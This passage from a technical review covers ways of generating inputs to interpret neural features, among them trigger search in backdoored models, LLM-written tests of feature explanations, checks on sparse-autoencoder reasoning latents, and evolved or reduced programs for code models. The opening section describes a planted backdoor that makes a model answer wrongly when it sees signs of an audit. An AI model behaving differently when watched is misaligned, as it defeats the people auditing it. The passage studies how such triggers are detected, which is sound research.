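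An internal target can make the search easier. One model answers wrongly when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. When EPO searched for texts that produced the wrong answers, the results looked nothing like the real triggers, and GPT-4o could always tell them apart. Graham and colleagues then used examples of the trigger to find a direction inside the model that detects it, and had EPO maximize that direction instead. The new texts included the words "auditing" and "OSHA", the name of a US workplace safety agency. This method required examples of the trigger that an investigator would be trying to find, but the result suggests that the earlier failure came partly from the target, not only from the search.

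De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoided the need for examples by taking a direction from the weights. They planted each trigger by adding two vectors to the model, one that detects the trigger and one that produces the response, and gave their generator the detecting vector. For 32 triggers that were ordinary topics, such as Norway or violins, 69 per cent of the generated texts named the topic, compared with 49 per cent of texts from a corpus search, which was run on half of these models. For 16 triggers that were three-digit codes, none of the generated texts named the code, while 5 per cent of the corpus texts did. The vector can point either way, and these figures use whichever direction gave the better result. Counting both directions equally lowers the generator's result for topics to 35 per cent. A language model's estimate of which text is likely helps to find a topic that people write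 about, but not to choose between arbitrary numbers.

Someone who can examine the weights may not need to search for inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a test on six small models, each with a different two-word trigger phrase. A statistic computed from the weights was used to pick out one token in each model. With two of the three baselines, that token belonged to the trigger phrase in all six models. With the third, it belonged to the trigger phrase in four models and to a decoy phrase in the other two.

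## Text written by language models to test explanations of features

Language models can also write text to test whether an explanation of a feature is right. The explanation has to predict how the feature will respond to the text, and it should predict that the feature will stay inactive on some of the text. The text doesn't have to activate the feature as strongly as possible. In ContextBench, GPT-4o's sentences activated most latents only weakly, which counted as failure, but in a test of an explanation, a sentence that fits the explanation and leaves the feature inactive is useful evidence against the explanation.

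### From an explanation to a prediction

A language model reads texts that activate a feature and proposes an explanation, such as "birds". It then writes some texts that fit the explanation and some that don't, and a program runs them all through the network under study. If the feature's activations don't match the explanation, the model revises it and tests it again on new texts.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, went through the loop once, without revising anything. Their features are groups of neurons that tend to be active together. GPT-4o-mini described each feature after reading the inputs that activate it most. From each description they generated five sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. A sentence's value is the highest similarity between the feature and the network's activations at any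 token, and the feature's score is

S = log(average value of fitting sentences / average value of neutral sentences)

More than 75 per cent of the features had a positive score, which means they responded more strongly to the fitting sentences than to the neutral ones. A minority responded more strongly to the neutral sentences.

An explanation can easily get a positive score, because sentences that fit it are easy to tell apart from neutral ones. For example, a feather detector and a bird detector could both respond to sentences about birds and not to sentences about tax returns. A near miss, such as a sentence about a feathered hat, can distinguish the two.

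Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, therefore include near misses in their score. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B the share of the second group that doesn't, the score is

S = 2AB / (A + B)

For the feather detector, "birds" might get A = 0.9 but only B = 0.3, because feathers in hats and pillows also activate the feature. The score is then 0.45, well below the plain average of 0.6, so an explanation that covers many cases still scores low if its boundary is poor.

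### Features that seem to track reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used generated text to test the common claim that some sparse autoencoder latents represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing activations on text with and without the property of interest, and keeping the latents that differ most. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this as one of the two main ways to find features for steering a model.

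For the reasoning set, Ma and colleagues used written-out solutions to hard mathematics problems or, in a second version, answers to general questions with their reasoning spelled out. The comparison set came from the Pile. They cut the texts to 64 tokens, took each latent's highest activation on each text, and computed Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation

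The standard deviation here is pooled across the two sets. The 100 latents with the highest d were the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 1 would mean that a random reasoning text activates the latent more strongly than a random Pile text 76 per cent of the time.

The two sets also differ in wording. Written-out reasoning contains many words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore", and a latent that detects only these words would get a high d. The choice of reasoning text also matters, as the choice of corpus did for BERT's neurons. In the Gemma 3 models, the 100-candidate lists from the two reasoning sets shared only 11 to 32 latents.

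Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect latents that detect words. Suppose that reasoning text adds two things to a model's activations: a cue of size a in one fixed direction, and a varying part of total size b spread evenly over m other directions. An autoencoder with a sparsity penalty λ shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With a = b = 1, m = 100 and λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other coordinates have a typical size of only 0.1, so about 95 per cent of them become zero, and the varying part keeps only about 1 per cent of its squared size. Ma and colleagues present this argument only as motivation. It depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own apart from the cue, which is close to what the experiments are meant to test.

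They call a latent a genuine reasoning feature if it is active on reasoning, stays inactive on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and remains active when the reasoning is reworded.

### Inserting a latent's favourite tokens

The token-injection test covers the second condition. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the latent's average activation on them in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few of the top tokens into 500 passages from the Pile and compared the activations with those on passages without the tokens. They used eight insertion methods, which included putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage, replacing existing words with them, inserting common two- or three-token sequences, and adding the words that usually come before the token.

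A latent's result is the largest d that any of the eight methods produced. Ma and colleagues call a rise large if d is at least 0.8 and small if it is between 0.2 and 0.5. The table shows the share of candidates that reached each level, averaged over layers and both kinds of reasoning text.

| Model | Large rise | At least a small rise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 83% |
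| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 50% |

According to the abstract, 45 to 90 per cent of candidates become active after injection. That range comes from the first three models and includes small rises in activation. If Cohen's d is 0.2 and activations are normally distributed, a passage with the injected tokens would activate the latent more than a passage without them only 56 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence that the latent is a word detector. Large rises are better evidence. They occurred for 23 to 66 per cent of candidates in the individual experiments on the same three models, but were rare in the two Gemma 2 models.

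Mean activations can also make the effect of injection look more complete than it was. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the mean activation was 417 on plain passages, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, so injection closed 94 per cent of the gap between plain and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure injection closed only 36 per cent of the gap. A few latents with very large activations probably dominate the means.

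### Whether injection makes the text unnatural

Adding three words of reasoning to the start of a passage about something else produces text that nobody would write. Average cross-entropy might not reveal this, because three unlikely tokens barely raise the average over a whole passage.

How much a passage's strangeness matters depends on the claim. If a latent represents only reasoning, it should not activate on a stray "therefore" in any text, so activation even in a strange passage is evidence against that claim. But the test can't measure how often such words activate the latent in ordinary text without reasoning. A fairer test of ordinary behaviour would compare passages from the Pile that already contain the words with similar passages that don't.

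None of the eight methods inserts random tokens, so some of the rise could come from disrupting the passage rather than from the particular words. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 500 passages on each side a d of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. But a latent that responds to disrupted text would also pass that threshold. In the one case for which Ma and colleagues compare the methods, putting tokens at the front had the largest effect for about 70 per cent of latents, while the methods that preserve context seldom did. They take this to mean that the presence of the token is enough, but the same result would be expected if the oddness of the text contributed. The start of a text can also be unusual in itself. The Qwen Team found extremely large activations there in some of its models and left them out when training its autoencoders. Inserting the top tokens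 of an unrelated latent in the same positions would separate the effect of the particular tokens from the effects of disruption and position.

A latent can also respond to both words and reasoning. Suppose its activation is

f = 2c + 2r

where c is 1 if a cue word is present and r is 1 if the text contains reasoning. Injecting the cue into other text raises f from 0 to 2, so the latent looks like a word detector. Reasoning without the cue also gives 2. Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out mixed latents of this kind, or reasoning spread over many latents. To detect a mixed latent, one has to remove the cue from reasoning text as well as add it to other text.

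### Counterexamples from Gemini 3 Pro

The next test covered latents on which injection had a negligible effect, up to 20 for each combination of model, layer and reasoning set. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read each latent's top tokens and the reasoning texts that activated it most, and proposed a pattern that the latent might detect. It then wrote five texts with the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the original texts that kept their reasoning.

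A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the latent's activation on it exceeded half of the highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the latent's activation on it was below a twentieth of that highest value. Gemini repeated the process until it had three counterexamples of each kind, for at most ten rounds, and then judged whether the latent was genuine.

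It judged none of the 248 latents from the first three models in the table to be genuine, and was highly confident that 236 of them tracked something else. None of 117 latents from the other three models passed either.

One latent of Gemma 3 4B was strongly active on children's arithmetic problems in which the writer announces each step. It was also active on a text that begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." It was almost inactive on a paraphrase of an arithmetic problem that included the sentence "With 4 bananas and 2 buddies, division is the necessary operation." Gemini's explanation was that the latent detects phrases like "I need to" and "I should". The low activation on the paraphrase supports this well, because the paraphrase keeps the arithmetic.

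Other examples are weaker. The numerical thresholds apply only to the activation, and Gemini decided which texts contain reasoning. A person working out which tyre needs air is arguably reasoning. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning in the original. In one original text, the writer thinks through which ethical problems to consider in AI development, while the paraphrase only states that biased training data is a major risk. A latent that tracks thinking a problem through should be inactive on the second text. Blind ratings of whether each text contains reasoning would have shown how many counterexamples are valid.

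The number of attempts also makes the test hard to pass. A latent that correctly stays inactive on 90 per cent of texts without reasoning would still produce at least three false positives in 50 attempts about 89 per cent of the time. The finding of zero genuine latents is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the speed of the failures is more informative. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 latents, and for 115 of them Gemini needed only one or two rounds, which means at most ten texts of each kind. The latent in the example would produce at least three false positives in ten attempts only 7 per cent of the time. Most of the tested latents must have been much less selective than that, at least on texts written to exploit their weaknesses. Running the same procedure on a latent known to track something abstract would show whether any latent can pass.

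### Generating texts like a latent's own examples

If a latent is inactive on text written to match its explanation, the explanation may be wrong, or the latent may miss some cases of what it represents. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tried to measure only the second problem, so they left explanations out of their procedure. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it.

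For each latent, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short passages that activate it from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were its top examples, and the other five were a sample weighted towards higher activations. They gave GPT-4.1-mini these passages with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to write ten new ones that keep whatever the examples share and vary whatever differs between them. Sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate the latent. In early trials, they also gave the model a written description of the latent, and the new passages activated it less often. They think the descriptions were sometimes too general, so an explanation can lose information that the examples contain.

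Most latents had high sensitivity, but average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. In autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues also compared seven types of autoencoder with smaller dictionaries, and sensitivity fell with size in all seven. At a given size, autoencoders that allowed more latents to be active at once had higher sensitivity.

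A low score might just mean that the generated texts did not resemble the latent's real examples. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, they rated 79 per cent "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". They rated 83 per cent of 24 real activating texts "indistinguishable", and all 16 texts written for other latents "unrelated" or "weakly related". One annotator was an author, but because the ratings were blind, this check was much better than the one Ma and colleagues' counterexamples received.

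However, the annotators judged similarity as people see it, and a latent may depend on something people overlook. Larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower latents, so part of the decline may come from texts that miss a narrow condition. Tian and colleagues also mention a known fault of sparse autoencoders that would have the same effect. A latent for mathematics can stay inactive on algebra because a separate algebra latent is active. In that case the mathematics latent has a real gap, and someone using it to find mathematical text would miss the algebra.

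Some failures came from how GPT-4.1-mini writes. In about 30 per cent of its passages, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should activate the latent, and such passages failed more often. In one large dictionary, Tian and colleagues found eight easily interpreted latents with a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the reason may be that the texts opened with the key word.

The averages cover only a minority of the latents sampled from the largest dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples and those that often became inactive when the examples were cut short. This removed 51 per cent of the sampled latents in the dictionary of 65,000 and 79 per cent in the dictionary of a million. The decline with dictionary size appeared at every cut-off they tried for shortened examples, but they did not test rare latents or those that need a long context.

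They conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity. In the one dictionary for which they give numbers, 82 of 1,347 easily interpreted latents (about 6 per cent) were active on half or fewer of the new texts. With ten texts per latent, a single score has a standard error of up to 0.16, so some of those 82 may have a true sensitivity above one half. Poor sensitivity seems to be uncommon among the latents they could test, but it is a serious problem for anybody who wants to use a particular latent as an alarm.

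### Agents that revise their own explanations

In 2026, two groups published agents that both test explanations and revise them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes 12 prompts expected to activate a feature and 12 matched controls for each explanation. The agent scores the explanation on seven measures and proposes a revision based on the weakest scores. One latent was first labeled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After revision, the best explanations all mentioned informal French.

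They report that a revised explanation ranked above the original for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures don't show that revision helps, because the original was ranked against up to four revised versions. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80 per cent of the time. Gemini and Claude were close to that level, and GPT-4o mini was well below it. A direct comparison between the original and the final version, on prompts that neither had influenced, would be more informative.

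The evidence is stronger for DAFI, Liu and colleagues' agent. On 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B, its explanations scored 91.4 per cent on the measure that combines coverage with near misses, compared with 78.3 per cent for SAGE, an earlier agent that used a similar amount of computation. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, scored 94.0 per cent on 25 latents when it could run without a limit, but it processed about 18 times as many tokens.

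DAFI chooses its next step according to what failed. If prompts that should activate the latent don't, DAFI narrows the explanation and writes new prompts. If near misses activate the latent, DAFI adds exclusions and writes harder near misses. It also keeps notes on revisions that worked. After 120 latents, these notes had raised the share of new latents that passed all of DAFI's tests from 58 to 92 per cent.

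Those tests also cover what a latent does to the model's output, which can differ from what activates it. One latent is active on text about tourism, and strengthening it makes the names of destinations such as Malibu more likely. Among 215 latents with good explanations of both their activating inputs and their effects on output, the two meanings differed or had no established connection for 71 per cent, so a correct explanation of what activates a latent is often incomplete.

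### Narrow style and shared assumptions

Text from a language model is fluent but can be repetitive. Tian and colleagues compared pairs of examples of the same latent and found that 28 per cent of generated pairs shared a sequence of at least two tokens ending at the activating token, compared with 18 per cent of real pairs. Fluent text can also be very unlikely. One counterexample that Gemini wrote for Ma and colleagues begins "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply" and uses "thoroughly" and "accurately" in the next two sentences. The grammar is correct, but the text is packed with the latent's trigger words, much like an injected passage.

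The same narrowness affects *activation classifiers*, small models that read a network's activations to flag, for example, a dangerous conversation. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained them on conversations from four language models to recognize high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The classifiers needed a median of 22 conversations to make half of the possible improvement on each of the first two concepts, and 164 on the third. But for any single kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples of that kind were enough under all three concepts. Instruction following needs more data mainly because learning to spot one kind of failure, such as an unjustified refusal, helps little with spotting another, such as contradicting a document. Tests on generated text made this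 problem look smaller than it is. When a classifier trained on one kind of conversation was tested on the others, its typical score on generated text was 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions, where 0.5 is chance. On conversations built from existing datasets, the scores were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Classifiers trained on the right kind of dataset conversation reached 0.99 or more, while those trained on generated versions levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, even with more generated text of the same sort.

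The assumptions behind a model's test sentences are harder to detect than their style. For example, a model might give the explanation "horse racing" for the neuron in the image-caption network that responds to both horse racing and motorcycle racing. As near misses, the same model might write about horses grazing, pulling carts or appearing at a show. None of these would activate the neuron, so the explanation would get a perfect score. A sentence about motorcycle racing would refute the explanation, but a model that treats horses as the essential part is unlikely to write one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that their results depend on the model's ability to write informative tests, which is generally weaker for abstract features.

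If an explanation and the text used to test it share assumptions, a failure is more trustworthy than a success. A valid counterexample refutes an explanation no matter who wrote it, so shared assumptions can't explain why the reasoning latents failed. They could explain some of DAFI's high scores, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro proposed the explanations, wrote the test prompts and revised both. To guard against this bias, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score the explanations again. It agreed with 87 per cent of the decisions about output effects and 80 per cent of those about how inputs and outputs are related. But it didn't rescore the explanations of what activates a latent, where the choice of near misses matters most.

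Having a different model write the near misses would help if it saw the activating examples but not the explanation. Two models may still make the same guess from the same examples, so a search that doesn't depend on anyone's guess is safer. DAFI includes such a search, which puts every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the latent. In at least one case, it found activating tokens that were missing from the available corpus examples. Explanations that started from this search reached 88.5 per cent after revision, compared with 91.4 per cent for those that started from corpus examples. For a single latent, the search processed 87 per cent fewer tokens than a pass over the corpus. It would find a neuron that responds to the word "motorcycle" even if nobody had thought of motorcycles. It can't find a latent's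 response to a whole argument or a long description. The best way to find unexpected responses of that kind is to look for natural text on which the latent is active but, according to the explanation, shouldn't be.

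## Programs evolved and reduced under a grammar

A language model accepts any string of tokens, so a search over ordinary text can produce odd inputs but not invalid ones. But one missing bracket stops a Java method from parsing, and some networks for code can't process a method that doesn't parse, because they take the parsed program as input. Researchers therefore build the rules of the programming language into the search. Every candidate is then valid, but it can still be very unlike code that people write.

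### Building programs from rules

A *context-free grammar* is a list of replacement rules that defines which strings belong to a language. In *A Grammar-based Evolutionary Approach for Assessing Deep Neural Source Code Classifiers*, Saletta and Ferretti write it as G = (N, T, A, P). N contains the non-terminals, which are placeholders such as "statement", and T contains the terminals, which are pieces of finished code. A is the placeholder from which every program starts, and P is the set of rules for replacing placeholders. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its placeholder regardless of what surrounds it.

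The following toy grammar generates fragments of Java-like code. Words in capitals are placeholders.

| Placeholder | Rule 0 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMT | VAR = EXPR; | while (VAR > 0) { STMT } | STMT STMT |
| EXPR | VAR | EXPR + EXPR | (int) VAR |
| VAR | x | y | |

A genome lists which rule to apply each time a placeholder comes up. For example, a genome might contain the lists STMT: 1, 0; EXPR: 2; and VAR: 0, 1, 0. At each step, the decoder replaces the leftmost placeholder, using the next unused number from that placeholder's list to choose the rule.

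| Number used | Program so far |
|---|---|
| (start) | STMT |
| STMT: 1 | while (VAR > 0) { STMT } |
| VAR: 0 | while (x > 0) { STMT } |
| STMT: 0 | while (x > 0) { VAR = EXPR; } |
| VAR: 1 | while (x > 0) { y = EXPR; } |
| EXPR: 2 | while (x > 0) { y = (int) VAR; } |
| VAR: 0 | while (x > 0) { y = (int) x; } |

The finished program contains a *cast to integer*, written (int), which converts a value to a whole number. A mutation changes one number in the genome. If the 2 in the EXPR list becomes a 1, the expression becomes EXPR + EXPR. The genome is then too short to finish the program, so the algorithm draws the missing numbers at random. If it draws 0 and 0 for the two new expressions and 1 for the extra variable, the program becomes while (x > 0) { y = x + y; }. Every mutation of this kind gives a program that parses, whereas deleting a random character from the text often breaks the syntax.

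*Grammatical evolution* searches over such genomes. It decodes a population of them, scores the resulting programs, and mutates and recombines the best genomes to make the next generation. The original version kept one list of numbers for all placeholders, so a change near the start could alter the meaning of every later number. Saletta and Ferretti used a newer version with a separate list for each placeholder, so mutating an expression leaves the loop around it intact.

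Code that parses can still be faulty. The loop in the first example never ends if x starts above zero, and a compiler would reject it unless other code declares x and y. A context-free grammar can't require variables to be declared, because its rules apply regardless of the surrounding program.

### Evolving programs for CuBERT

CuBERT is a version of BERT for source code, published in 2020. Saletta and Ferretti studied three copies of it that check Python functions for a misused variable, a wrong operator or swapped operands. Their grammar allowed little more than two variables, whole-number arithmetic, and if and while statements. For each copy, they searched for functions with an output near 1, near 0 and near the decision threshold of 0.5, and found them in every case. Most of these functions have no purpose, which makes it hard to tell whether their operands are in the wrong order, so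 Saletta and Ferretti didn't treat the outputs as errors. Still, CuBERT gave confident outputs for code that nobody would write, so its confidence is no sign that an input is natural.

Ferretti and Saletta then studied activations instead of output in *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?* (2022). They fine-tuned two copies of CuBERT on Java methods from the Juliet Test Suite, a US National Security Agency collection of test programs with known flaws. One copy detects possible division by zero, and the other detects excessively large memory allocations.

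CuBERT has 24 layers, each with 1,024 neurons at 512 positions, so a layer produces 524,288 activations. For each layer and each of several concepts, Ferretti and Saletta trained a linear classifier to separate methods with the concept from methods without it. If h is the list of activations, the classifier computes

d = (w · h + b) / ‖w‖

where w and b are learned. The result is the signed distance from a flat boundary, positive on the side of the concept. The direction w is the feature, and searching for a program with a high d is activation maximization.

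They chose four concepts that a simple program can check: a cast to integer, at least 12 square brackets, a cyclomatic complexity above 10 (roughly, more than ten branches, loops and conditions), and both taking and returning an array. A fifth concept consisted of random labels. Each concept had 2,000 methods, half of them positive. The classifiers were about 91 per cent accurate for complexity in every layer and 80 to 90 per cent accurate for casts. For random labels, their accuracy stayed near 50 per cent in all layers.

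The random labels are a necessary control because there are far more activations than methods, so a linear boundary can fit almost any labelling of its training data. The result near 50 per cent indicates that the other accuracies don't come from this ability to fit arbitrary labels. A classifier could still be using something correlated with its concept. For instance, a method with many branches is usually long, and length may be easy to read from the activations. Comparing methods of equal length would show how much of the 91 per cent depends on length.

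For each concept, Ferretti and Saletta took the layer where the classifier worked best and evolved 200 programs for 12 generations. In half of the experiments, they maximized d under a simplified Java grammar and assumed that the programs were safe. In the other half, they minimized d under a grammar that put vulnerable lines into every program. The four concepts, two flaws and two directions of search gave 16 experiments, each with about 2,200 different programs. They then split each experiment's programs into a higher-d half and a lower-d half, and measured how often CuBERT correctly detected whether the flaw was present.

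The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the higher-d half first. It leaves out the programs with an inserted flaw because the memory detector was right on all of them.

| Concept | Memory detector, safe programs | Division detector, safe programs | Division detector, flawed programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast to integer | 100 / 80 | 30 / 60 | 20 / about 0 |
| Many square brackets | 90 / 80 | 40 / 60 | 20 / about 0 |
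| High complexity | 90 / 80 | 70 / 70 | 30 / 30 |
| Array in and array out | 50 / 70 | 20 / 50 | 30 / 10 |

Ferretti and Saletta conclude that every concept except complexity makes the division detector more likely to label a program vulnerable, whether or not it is. They also suggest that the misclassified programs show which features of code can deceive a detector.

The division detector may not work on these programs. In the higher-d half for casts, it labelled 70 per cent of the safe programs vulnerable but only 20 per cent of those with an inserted flaw. Averaging its accuracy on safe and flawed programs gives 25 to 50 per cent in every row and both halves, no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The two groups come from different grammars and opposite searches, so the average is only a rough guide. But the detector had been highly accurate on Juliet methods, and its accuracy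 on evolved programs is weak evidence of how it handles code like that.

Ferretti and Saletta also took 100 real Juliet methods that the memory detector had correctly labelled vulnerable and counted how many lay on each concept's side of the boundary. The share was 100 per cent for casts, 74 per cent for brackets, 58 per cent for complexity and 26 per cent for arrays, compared with 49 per cent for random labels. Casts therefore accompany this flaw in Juliet. Among the evolved safe programs, however, a stronger cast signal lowered the share that the detector labelled vulnerable from 20 per cent to zero, and a stronger array signal raised it from 30 to 50 per cent. All four concepts shifted the detector's answers in the opposite direction from what the real methods would suggest.

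The disagreement has two possible explanations. The evolved programs may have isolated what the detector depends on, as synthesis is meant to, while the count on real methods measures only what accompanies the flaw. Or the evolved programs may be so strange that the detector no longer responds as it usually does. Editing real methods would help to decide between these explanations. Adding (int) before a variable that is already an int doesn't change how a Java method runs, so researchers could add such casts to safe Juliet methods and see whether the detector's answers change.

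### Distance without the concept

Ferretti and Saletta describe their evolved programs as "syntactically correct but semantically meaningless", and they take a higher d to mean that the concept is more strongly present. That is reasonable for methods like those they trained the classifier on, but the search targets programs with extreme values of d, where the classifier has to extrapolate.

Suppose a layer has just two activations, h₁ for casts and h₂ for length, and that in the training data every method with a cast is also long. Methods with casts lie at (1, 1) and the others at (−1, −1). The boundary that keeps the greatest distance from both groups gives

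d = (h₁ + h₂) / √2

which classifies every training method correctly and puts those with casts at a distance of 1.41. A very long program without a cast, at (−1, 9), has a distance of 8/√2 ≈ 5.66. By this measure it contains four times as much of the concept as a method that really has a cast. If adding lines raises d more easily than adding casts, evolution will produce such programs.

The problem would be easy to detect with these concepts, because a parser can count casts, brackets and branches. If d keeps rising across generations while the number of casts stays the same, the search has found something other than casts. One could also evolve programs for the classifier trained on random labels. If CuBERT's accuracy also shifts by 20 or 30 points on those programs, the shifts come from pushing programs to an extreme rather than from the concept. The 16 experiments covered only the four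 meaningful concepts.

A peer reviewer of *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?* asked for more baselines and for ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which matter. Ferretti and Saletta added the random labels in response but no ablations, saying they could not cleanly remove a whole layer.

The number of programs also makes the comparison look more precise than it is. Programs in one evolutionary run descend from common ancestors, so 1,100 of them provide much less evidence than 1,100 independent ones would. In the memory-detector search for programs without casts, no program had a negative d. The inserted vulnerable lines may have contained something the classifier treats as a cast, in which case the lower-d half still had a cast signal.

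*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason for caution about such classifiers. Vasson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of five language models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, to detect the roles that variables play, such as adding up a total or holding the best value found so far. On pairs of similar variables with and without a role, the classifiers scored about 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then collected 1,698 edits that removed a variable's role and compared each edited program with its original. The classifiers gave the original a higher score in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs, but they still labelled 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables as having the role.

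So a score can fall when the concept disappears but stay above the threshold. A search that accepts every program scoring above the threshold would accept many in which the variable doesn't have the role.

### Shrinking a program

A researcher can start with a real program, rather than build one from nothing, and remove everything the network doesn't need for its prediction. *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) does this with Code2Vec and Code2Seq, two networks that predict a Java method's name from its code. For example, Code2Vec predicts "swap" for three assignments that exchange the values of a and b through a temporary variable. Reduction holds a prediction fixed instead of maximizing an activation, but it also produces artificial inputs that researchers present as explanations.

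The reducer parses the program into a tree, in which a loop is a branch and the statements inside it are smaller branches. It removes a branch only if the remaining code still parses, and it keeps the change only if the network still predicts the same name. One deletion can make another possible, so the reducer keeps going over the tree until it can't remove anything more.

Rabin and colleagues compared this grammar-based reducer with an older one that ignores the grammar and deletes stretches of tokens. All of the grammar-based reducer's candidates were valid programs, compared with only about 10 per cent of the older reducer's. On average, the grammar-based reducer removed 20 per cent more tokens and took 70 per cent fewer steps. For methods of about 100 lines, it needed 8 minutes instead of 17.

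These figures measure efficiency. The older method backtracks when a candidate is invalid, so the low rate mostly means that it wastes attempts. Removing more tokens gives a shorter explanation, but the network may have relied on some of the removed tokens in the original program. Suppose a network predicts "main" whenever a method contains either the name Main or a parameter called args, and a method contains both. A reducer that deletes args first will end with Main, and one that deletes Main first will end with args. Each result shows that the remaining token is enough for the prediction, but not that the deleted one would also have been enough.

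The reducers also kept different parts of a method for which Code2Seq predicted the name "main". Deleting single characters left the identifier Main in the body, deleting tokens left the parameter args, and the grammar-based reducer left the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues present these results as several explanations of one prediction. The results also show how much an explanation depends on which deletions the reducer tries.

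The explanation can also include tokens that remain only because the grammar requires them. Rabin and colleagues call a token "key" for a method name if it remains in at least half of the reduced programs with that name. For Code2Seq and the names "setUp" and "init", the only key token after grammar-based reduction was void, which marks a method that returns nothing. Java requires an ordinary method to state a return type, so the reducer could not have deleted void alone, even if Code2Seq ignores it. Replacing void with int would test whether the prediction depends on it. For the name "get", Code2Seq had no key tokens.

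The best evidence that reduction finds variables the models rely on comes from another experiment, in which Rabin and colleagues renamed one variable at a time to "var" in the original methods. For Code2Seq, 93 of the 658 changes (14 per cent) altered the predicted name. Grammar-based reduction had identified the renamed variable as key in 211 of these changes, and 80 of those (38 per cent) altered the prediction. Of the 447 changes to other variables, only 13 (3 per cent) did. For Code2Vec, the rates were 18 per cent for key variables and about 7 per cent for the others.

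These tests changed one name in complete methods written by people, so they support a claim about ordinary behaviour. They cover only variable names, and many key names, such as args and obj, are conventional and had probably been seen very often by the networks.

Rabin and colleagues report in their abstract that renaming variables in the reduced programs changed up to 65 per cent of predictions. This figure is less informative about how models behave on ordinary programs. Reduction preserves a prediction but makes it much easier to change, because a real method usually contains several clues to its name and a reduced one has lost most of them, so changing any remaining clue has a larger effect.

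### Valid code that nobody would write

An earlier version of the study, *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, 2022), objects that reduction without a grammar produces many "invalid and unnatural programs". Using a grammar solves only the problem of invalid programs.

Software researchers have measured the naturalness of code since 2012, usually by its cross-entropy under a model trained on other code. In *Dependency-Aware Code Naturalness*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made natural programs unnatural without changing what the programs do. They started with human-written Java solutions to 164 programming problems. One change renamed variables to VAR_1, VAR_2 and so on, everywhere they occurred. For instance, in a method that finds the largest number in an array, max = arr[i] became max = VAR_1[i]. The renamed program still parses and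 compiles.

Yang and colleagues found that renaming a single variable raised the unnaturalness score by 18 per cent on average, using a measure based on how well a few preceding tokens predict the next one. Renaming two variables raised it by 30 per cent, three by 42 per cent and four by 48 per cent. Even the smallest of these increases can make code much less probable. If a method of 100 tokens has a cross-entropy of 2 nats per token and this rises by 18 per cent, the total surprise grows by 36 nats, which makes the method e³⁶ (about 4 × 10¹⁵) times less probable. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because Yang and colleagues average over groups of related lines instead of whole methods.

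Measures of naturalness can miss code that is strange as a whole. Yang and colleagues inserted harmless loops that do nothing useful. An existing measure, which uses the network CodeBERT to score each line separately, changed by 2 per cent or less, presumably because each inserted line looked ordinary by itself. When they used CodeBERT to score groups of lines that depend on one another, the score changed by 19 to 33 per cent. Evolved programs could easily combine familiar lines in a pointless way too, so a fluency penalty for programs should score more than one line at a time.

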